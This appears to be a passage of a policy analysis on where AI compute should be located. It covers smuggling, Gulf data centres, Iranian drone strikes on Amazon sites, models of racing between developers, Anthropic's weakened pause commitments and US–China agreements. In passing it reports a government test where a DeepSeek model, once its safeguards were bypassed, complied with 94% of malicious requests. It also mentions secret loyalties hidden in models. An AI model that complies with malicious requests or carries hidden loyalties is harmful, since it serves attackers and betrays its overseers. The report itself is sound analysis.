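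Trade statistics are another possible sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trading partners' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording where goods came from, but a sixfold gap is large. At the price per unit of computing power in the largest alleged smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate.

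This evidence is less a warning about new holders than about selling chips to many countries without checking where they end up. Most of the alleged smuggling involved commercial middlemen, and a government that has paid for its own cluster as insurance has a strong reason to guard it. A modest plan might move ten percentage points of the world's compute to allies. Smugglers have already moved about three to China, which most supporters of such a plan want to exclude.

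A host country's electricity supply can also be a weak point. According to a paper from the Baker Institute (2025), a policy institute at Rice University, companies linked to China may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia, which could allow espionage or coercion. The paper describes possible influence, and owning a power plant is very different from sabotaging it. Still, a country that hosts data centres to reduce its dependence on Washington might find that Beijing has influence over their power supply.

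### Why the Gulf is the hardest case

The countries best placed to build quickly are often not the ones that supporters of spreading compute would choose. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known concentration of working AI chips. Gulf states were attracting developers with cheap energy and capital.

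The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In neighboring Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than six gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The two plans total 11 gigawatts, more than a third of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026 but only 3% of what Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

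The Emirati company G42 leads the Abu Dhabi project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Washington evidently saw those ties as a risk. Whether the deal lasts depends on how closely anyone monitors it and how much the UAE still wants American chips.

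Amodei puts non-democratic countries with large data centres third on his list of worrying actors, after China's Communist Party and democracies that are competitive in AI. Few of these non-democratic countries have companies that train frontier models, but their governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI running there for their own ends. He considers this a lesser risk than China, because a state that can run frontier AI at scale cannot necessarily develop better models.

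One gigawatt of compute is about as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 to run its models for around a billion people. If the Emirati government seized a cluster of that size with the models still on the machines, it would have far more AI than it needed to watch its whole population and run a very large hacking operation. If the operator managed to wipe the models first, the government would have only the chips and whatever open models were available, and Washington could refuse it new chips. Seizure would therefore make most sense in a crisis, such as a war or a succession struggle, when a ruler needs the AI at once and no longer cares about relations with the United States.

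Everyday misuse seems more likely than seizure. According to The Straits Times, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. A government that is already a customer can use AI against its critics without seizing anything, although the developer could refuse some uses or cut it off. Amodei also warns that several powers might balance one another while each represses its own people, who would have no powerful AI. Giving an autocracy compute might therefore reduce the danger of a single world power but leave the autocracy's subjects worse off.

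Amodei does see a case for building in such countries, particularly if companies from democracies control the sites, because it could help democracies compete with China. He thinks the danger is small unless the data centres are very large, and he advises caution in countries with weaker institutions and rule of law. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but that does not weaken his objection about institutions.

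### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during a war that had begun with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, and that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, regards this as the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

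The outages disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. An Iranian news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of it. Iran attacked these buildings as American assets, so hosting American compute had exposed the UAE and Bahrain to attack by America's enemies.

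Repairs have been slow. At the end of April, Amazon expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

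Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* describes the strikes as exposing the limits of that design, because an attack can damage several sites in a region at once. Customers with copies of their data on another continent did much better than those who relied on a second building nearby.

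Stargate UAE may be attacked next. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and mapped its supposed location near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the plans, reports that the UAE now expects to spread most of the five gigawatts over several sites instead of one campus. Officials are also considering interceptors against drones and missiles, underground halls and, for military data, rooms inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. The redesign may well protect the chips against a single raid, but every site would still be in one small country within Iran's range.

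Spreading compute reduces the danger of a crippling attack but raises the danger of a leak. If five distant sites each hold a fifth of the compute and each has a 5% chance of destruction, the chance of losing at least one is 23%, the same as for leaks. But losing one removes only a fifth of the compute, and the chance of losing all five is about one in three million. A thief, by contrast, can get the whole model from any one site. The Iranian strikes are therefore not simply evidence against spreading compute.

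### Whether new sites mean new holders

The leak arithmetic assumes that sites are independent, but many are not. Richardson and colleagues estimated that American companies run about half of the sites abroad by value. Amazon's sites in ten countries are separate targets for a drone, but Amazon sets the security rules, hires the guards and maintains the software for all of them.

Adding sites increases the risk much less if one company operates them all. Suppose the company has a 4% chance of a leak through a weakness common to all its sites, such as a dishonest engineer with access to everything, and each site adds a separate 1% chance. The total risk is about 5% with one site and just under 9% with five, compared with 23% for five independent holders that each have a 5% risk. A good operator may also protect weights in a small country better than that country's own government could.

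Sharing an operator lowers the risk, but it also lets Washington reach all five sites through the American company that runs them. To withstand an American political failure, the holders would need separate operators, staff and preferably models, which would bring the risk back towards 23%. Shared operators therefore suit a country mainly worried about theft, but not one mainly worried about Washington.

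Concentration also creates security problems. A single project with the world's best model is a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would probably put more effort into it and start earlier. If attackers have a fixed amount of effort, and their chance of success at each site is proportional to the effort they spend there, dividing the compute among five equally secure holders leaves the total risk about the same. Five holders with a 5% risk each would be safer than a single holder only if the single holder's risk were above 23%, which seems unlikely if it is well funded and competent.

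Protection from bombs requires distance between sites, and a large country can provide that without foreign holders. An American developer can put data centres in Texas, Virginia and Oregon and survive the loss of any one of them. Foreign sites become valuable when something affects the whole country at once, such as a major war, a collapse of the power grid or a government that turns against its own developers.

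## Racing: how more holders change the pace and the chance of slowing down

More holders could also make AI more dangerous without any theft or attack, by giving developers more rivals. Racing means that developers or states cut safety work to avoid being overtaken. How much racing a new holder adds depends on whether it builds its own frontier models and how close they come to the best ones.

### A model of the race

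Much of the later theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

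A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

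In the simplest case no team knows anyone's skill, not even its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. Suppose one of them lowers its level by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster for nothing. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

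(d/µ) × s × e = d/n

The safety level is therefore µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is larger than en, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
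|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about skill makes the race riskier in every row. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is the gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader takes almost no precautions when the gap is tiny and full precautions once the gap reaches e. This case is probably the closest to reality, because developers today can test one another's public models.

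More teams also mean more risk in every row, but risk can fall in other cases. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot (µ = 5, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only unskilled teams take risks and the winner of five is unlikely to be unskilled. If all skill is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

The formula for complete ignorance depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Developers in allied countries might be less hostile to each other than American and Chinese developers are, which would partly offset the effect of having more of them.

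The model also assumes that every team is equally likely to be the best. A European developer with a twentieth of the world's compute would probably lag well behind, and when skill is public, a team below second place has no effect on the leader's precautions. A weak newcomer would therefore add little racing and little insurance against an American political failure. A developer strong enough to make a difference after such a failure would also be strong enough to make American developers hurry.

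Gan (2026) gets a similar result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model closer to today's industry. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use for research instead of serving customers. Faster research improves a lab's odds of becoming the commercial leader but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab, and each lab considers only part of the risk it adds. In the model, two labs use 11% of their compute for research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. A shared rule on research compute would cut the risk for three labs from 75% to 6%.

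Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size. Each extra lab in this model also brings its own compute, whereas spreading compute mostly divides an existing stock. Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts those resources towards speed.

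### Hosting compute is different from developing models

In both models, a racer is a team that decides how careful to be, wherever it works. If Anthropic ran its models in Frankfurt, it would still choose its own precautions and have as many rivals as it has in Virginia. A government whose ministry runs an open-weight model on its own chips is a holder but adds no racer, while a state that pays a company to train frontier models does add one.

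This difference has a large effect in the portfolio model, where five independent holders had a break-even ratio of 3.4. Suppose the new holders also develop frontier models, and the extra racing adds six points to the risk of a catastrophe as bad as domination, the same amount the fourth lab adds in Gan's model. The nine-point cut in domination risk then leaves a net gain of about three points, and the break-even ratio rises to about 10. If racing adds more than about nine points, spreading compute is not worthwhile however bad domination would be.

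Hosting can still affect the race by strengthening a developer already in it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Hosting them helped Chinese developers stay close to American ones. The November rule on data centres with Chinese customers is meant to stop such access.

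Countries might also compete for data centres by relaxing their safety rules. Leicht's proposed inducements would not weaken safety testing, but a developer that can credibly threaten to move can bargain over testing too. Being able to leave protects the developer from a bad government, but it also helps the developer avoid good regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

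### The case for a wide lead

If close rivals make each other careless, one remedy is for one side to keep a large lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States and its allies should keep such a lead over China. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, governments have tightened export controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the best abilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, governments have left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

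Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in the United States and China to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a wide lead would give democracies time to set rules, and it expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

The formula for public skill supports the first part of this argument, because a leader with a large enough gap has no reason to skimp on safety. Anthropic's own evidence is less direct. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that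 Chinese developers are less careful, but they do not show that a close race makes anyone less careful.

A lead over China also doesn't reduce rivalry within the United States. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American developers share the frontier, and they could still be nearly tied. Gan's three labs race hard even without a foreign competitor.

A leader might not use its lead to slow down, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment. In the model, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Two tied firms both pause, unless they are already too far beyond that point. A close contest between firms that can watch each other may therefore involve less racing than Anthropic's argument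 implies.

Being far behind can also make people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their rivals' moves affected their choices more than their own willingness to take risks. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments. But if the finding holds for them, a wide American lead would make the governments behind it less careful, which would be dangerous if even a second-rate model could help make a pathogen.

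A lead in AI is also a risk if the leading state fails politically. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A two-year lead is most of that gap. Anthropic is willing to accept such a gap because it wants democracies to have the advantage, but how safe that advantage is depends on how safe their governments are.

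Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. In the paper, it asks governments to keep chips from its Chinese competitors, promote American AI abroad and act against companies that copy its models, all of which would help its business. These might still be good policies, but Anthropic's support is not independent evidence for them.

Spreading compute among allies would shorten America's compute lead over China only slightly. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the lead equals about 26 months of growth. Moving ten percentage points of world compute from America to its allies would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7.2 to 6.2 and the lead to about 24 months, even if the allies' chips contributed nothing to the common effort. The lead in models is much shorter, only several months by Anthropic's estimate, because copying and foreign data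 centres help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips. Closing those routes would do more to preserve the lead in models than keeping the ten points of compute in America.

### One Western project or several

Some people would go further than a national lead and merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence into one project, which would end the race among Western companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

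Forethought expects that merging Western AI developers into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger, and competition has good effects too, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling compute might widen the American lead over China and leave more time to slow down later, but it might also prompt China to centralise its own work, try harder to steal models, or blockade Taiwan. If the government had set up the project to beat China, pausing it at a critical moment would be politically difficult. It is also unclear whether a merger would increase or reduce the risk of theft, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more serious attacks.

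The effect of centralising on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct or find a secret loyalty in its models. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more easily than five. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably net bad because of these effects on power, though it is very uncertain. It thinks how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Readers who think that chance is much higher may reasonably prefer a single project if they expect it to slow the race.

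This analysis counts projects rather than countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are three projects under one government, and they gave that government a choice of suppliers during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Several American companies can expose one another's misconduct, but a failed American government could pressure all of them. Forethought's argument about power therefore applies more strongly to countries than to companies.

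Forethought thinks regulation could curb a race among Western developers, most of whom are in the United States, where one government could bind them all. This optimism is less justified if frontier compute is spread across countries. No single government could bind developers in Texas, Paris and Tokyo, so their governments would have to agree on common rules.

Even the United States has not limited the speed of the race. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Audits might make each model safer, but each company would still gain as much as before from being first.

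### Whether competition has weakened safety commitments

The clearest case is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

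In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's example was security against the most capable states, which RAND calls "currently not possible".

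The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

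Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, point out that a footnote had always let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances. The first version required an extreme emergency, while the second required only that a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They also think the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly measures or a pause.

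So the episode is good evidence that competition makes a company unwilling to promise a pause, but weaker evidence that competition has made any particular model less safe. Competition has also spread good practice. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first, though they worry that some of these companies will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

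An appendix to the July version of the policy shows how the number of developers affects what Anthropic will promise. It covers models that could replace all of the company's research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. While Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

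Every additional frontier developer makes both conditions harder to meet. If there were an independent 70% chance of getting such evidence for each competitor, the chance of getting it for all of them would be 49% with two competitors and 17% with five. A new state-backed developer that kept its safety work secret would be enough to release Anthropic from this promise, while a new data centre in an allied country would not affect it.

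### Agreements to slow down

No developer wants to pause alone, so slowing down probably requires an agreement, and agreements are easier among fewer parties. If each government wants its own assurance about all the others, the number of relationships to manage rises from one with two governments to ten with five. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) argues that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because nobody else can afford frontier training. It notes that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment covered by international export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the supply chain this concentrated so that governments can still restrain AI later, and treats verification between the United States and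 China as the key requirement.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that one study has shown a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but the smallest detectable site is unknown. A new holder with 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, far too many to hide in one place, but it could split them among 20 sites of 10,000 or hundreds of smaller ones. The paper does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the harder part.

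Information makes races riskier in the 2013 model because teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only hurry. Developers who keep checking on each other can also stop because a rival has stopped, so checking need not make a race riskier. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), delays in seeing what rivals are doing can sustain a race forever, and doubts about whether rivals are rational do even more damage. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes checking harder, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

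An agreement is easier to write with fewer parties, but a state with a large lead has less reason to sign one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If both care enough about catastrophe, both pause. If they are nearly level and care less, both race even if they expect to regret it. At levels of concern in between, both may prefer a joint pause but be afraid to pause first. If one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

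*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that two countries both benefit from holding back together, but a country that holds back alone is left exposed. An agreement lasts only while each side would have time to respond if the other secretly advanced, and that time is shorter when the two are nearly equal. This supports Anthropic's view that the United States should negotiate from a lead. However, the argument assumes a government that wants to avoid catastrophe and keeps its word. A failed government with a commanding lead might not want an agreement, and without other strong compute holders, nobody could penalize it for refusing.

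In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House and Chinese statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

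On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The new American limits on chips for Chinese companies took effect the same day.

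None of these reports mentions a limit on how fast either country develops AI. This may be because a leader with seven times its rival's compute sees little need to slow down, but distrust would explain it equally well.

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's compute. By the earlier rough estimate, the United States has some legal reach over 82% of it, and another 10% is in China. If ten percentage points of the American share went to independent holders, the two governments would cover about 82% in total, and a pause would need more parties to agree.

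Leaving one holder of compute out of a pause could have serious consequences. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the example of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Suppose a third holder had 10% of the world's compute when the pause began, stayed outside the agreement and kept growing its stock 2.5-fold a year. In a little over two years it would have as many chips as the United States had at the start of the pause, when the American share was 72%, and almost three years of the pause would remain. A country that only hosted American-run data centres would not create this gap in the pause, because Washington could order the operators to observe the pause there too.

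## Which countries should hold compute, and on what terms

A pause is easier to enforce when one government can give orders to data centres in many countries, but that power is dangerous if the government fails. Anyone deciding where to place compute has to weigh these two effects. Governments and researchers have considered keeping most compute in the leading state, building it in allied democracies, accepting a large share in China, and putting it under joint control. These options differ in how far they reduce domination harm and any-holder harm, whether the compute would keep working against Washington's wishes, and how they affect racing.

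### Mostly at home

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed where advanced AI chips could go. The United States and 18 close allies could buy them almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could buy practically none. Other countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the Gulf states, had a national cap on how much computing power they could import.

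Companies could avoid the national limits by getting BIS's approval as trusted operators. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company's chips would not count against its host country's allocation. In return, an approved American company had to keep at least 50% of its compute in the United States. It could put at most 25% outside the United States and the close allies, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries.

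A company with a million chips would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put the other 500,000 in allied countries, or up to 250,000 of them elsewhere. No non-allied country could have held more than 70,000 of the company's chips, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place all 250,000. The rule set no limit for any single ally, so all 500,000 could have gone to Britain.

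Limits on the share of its chips each company can put in a country still allow a large total there. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's compute. If each had put 7% of its chips in the UAE, the country would have hosted 5% of the world's compute, about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is more than half of what OpenAI was using at the time.

BIS wanted the rule to give the industry a predictable three-year plan and to limit "the unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models" and of the largest clusters. Approved companies would have had to meet strict standards on cybersecurity, staff vetting and ownership, and the rule also controlled exports of some closed models' weights. These were sensible protections against theft because they set a minimum standard for every site, and a group of sites is about as secure as its weakest member.

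The rule offered no protection against a failure of the American government. American companies would have owned the chips wherever they were located, so the domination risk in the portfolio model would have stayed at 10%, the chance that the American government fails. The rule would have added no developers to the race. It would also have made holding compute harder for countries outside the allied group, because their own purchases counted against their allocation while those of an approved American company did not.

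The Diffusion Rule's main requirements never took effect. Morrison Foerster recounts that in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies. The administration promised a new system but left the details open, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the old guidance still applied. The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

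Current policy restricts customers more than places. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries, to two further groups of countries that include the Gulf states, and to the five countries added in November, where American companies are largely exempt. Under the November rule, operators can serve Chinese companies without a licence up to a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

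These rules don't require an American company to keep half its chips at home. A company with a million chips could put 700,000 in Malaysia, ten times the old limit, as long as its suppliers reported the shipments.

### Building in allied democracies

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), proposes that a loose network of democracies, led by the United States, build and govern AI together, working with the Gulf states without relying on them. One reason is that the American grid may be unable to power everything that American companies want to build. The paper cites estimates that AI data centres worldwide will need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The United States added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Opposition to data centres is also growing in American states, and many countries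 require companies to process some data locally.

Researchers modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in ten countries over 12 years to find out what attracts data centres to a country. Speed mattered most. A year's delay cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, because such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new. Doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks $338 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They advise allies to speed up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies.

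The country ranking is less reliable than the finding about delay because the timelines are judgements based on a few projects and the model assumes that chips earn the same everywhere. Cloud prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so even half of the Korean premium would outweigh South Korea's 16 extra months of delay.

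These figures also give a rough price for spreading compute. If a German site takes 18 months longer to build than an American one, the delay costs about $825 million in lost value. A tenth of the world's compute at the start of 2026 was about three gigawatts, or 30 such sites, so the delay from building it in Germany would have cost about $25 billion. That is less than 4% of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies will spend on compute clusters this year. Companies might not accept that cost voluntarily, but governments could afford to cover it.

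The authors want the coalition to bind allies to American technology, and do not offer it mainly as protection against an unreliable United States. They call allied worries about American reliability "understandable", but argue that American technology, capital and leadership "remain indispensable". They think coalitions without the United States would be too small to compete with China or would force democracies into unequal partnerships. When they say allied sites reduce the risk of concentration, they mean that losing one facility does less damage when there are others.

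Some of their arguments to allies do apply to Washington, though. They warn that a foreign provider could restrict a country's access to AI in a crisis and that nobody can stockpile AI services. Like Leicht, they compare host countries to members of OPEC, which can take supply offline. For most allies the foreign provider is American. The coalition would still leave American companies running many of the sites, so a host could shut those sites down but not run them alone.

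Hosting compute does not add developers to the race. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to shift where compute is built rather than speed up building overall. Like Anthropic, they expect a clear lead for democracies to reduce racing.

They also suggest that a successor to the Diffusion Rule could favour members of the coalition, perhaps after negotiation with allies. Negotiation would make it a better hedge than the original, which the US government wrote alone and could drop four months later without anyone else's agreement. Breaking an agreement with a dozen allies would at least strain relations with them.

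### A larger share for China

China's compute is the hardest for Washington to switch off, because China has its own chip designer, operators and frontier developers. China also already holds compute, so a larger Chinese share would not add another government to those that could misuse AI. Some people who worry about a single dominant power therefore see a strong China as a useful balance.

In the portfolio model, this argument depends on how China and a failed American government would treat each other. Suppose China's government counts as already failed, because it has no effective domestic check, and 25 percentage points of the world's compute move from the United States to China, leaving the United States with 47% and China with 35%. If the American government then failed and the two remained enemies, neither would have a majority, and the domination risk would fall from 10% to zero.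 If they cooperated, they would have 82% between them, and the risk would still be 10%. However, hostility between them also makes a war or a reckless race more likely.

The same assumption weakens the case for allied holders. In the earlier example, the United States held 49%, China 10% and three allies about 14% each. The domination risk was 3.4%, calculated with a 10% chance that China's government fails. If China's government has already failed and would join a failed American one, they hold 59% together and the risk returns to 10%. If China would join nobody, the risk is 2.7%. To be safe even from a partnership between Washington and Beijing, the US share would have to fall to about 39%, which means moving 33 points in total to other countries.

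China might also not need a majority of compute to dominate. If AI favours attackers or small leads compound, 35% could be enough. Like Davidson and his co-authors, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI could free rulers from their dependence on workers and armies. A larger Chinese share would also make the race closer, shrinking the American compute lead from about 26 months to four.

They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause catastrophic accidents, because officials hide bad news and nobody can criticise the plan. Their examples are the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the destruction of the Aral Sea. They also quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks such governments are "more likely to make unsafe decisions" about powerful AI.

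Democracies hide problems too. The company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant had falsified safety records for years before the 2011 accident. But a Japanese parliamentary commission published a damning report the next year, whereas the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. These two cases show how secrecy can happen, but not how often it does. An AI accident would release no radiation for neighbouring countries to detect, so it could stay secret for longer.

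China has also held roughly a tenth of the world's compute for some time without causing a catastrophe. A government can lack checks on its power without causing any-holder harm, and the model probably overstates the risk of that harm by treating the two as the same.

The US government has recently tried to let China buy more compute, for commercial and diplomatic reasons rather than to balance power. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The January 2026 rule then eased licensing for the chip, subject to security conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

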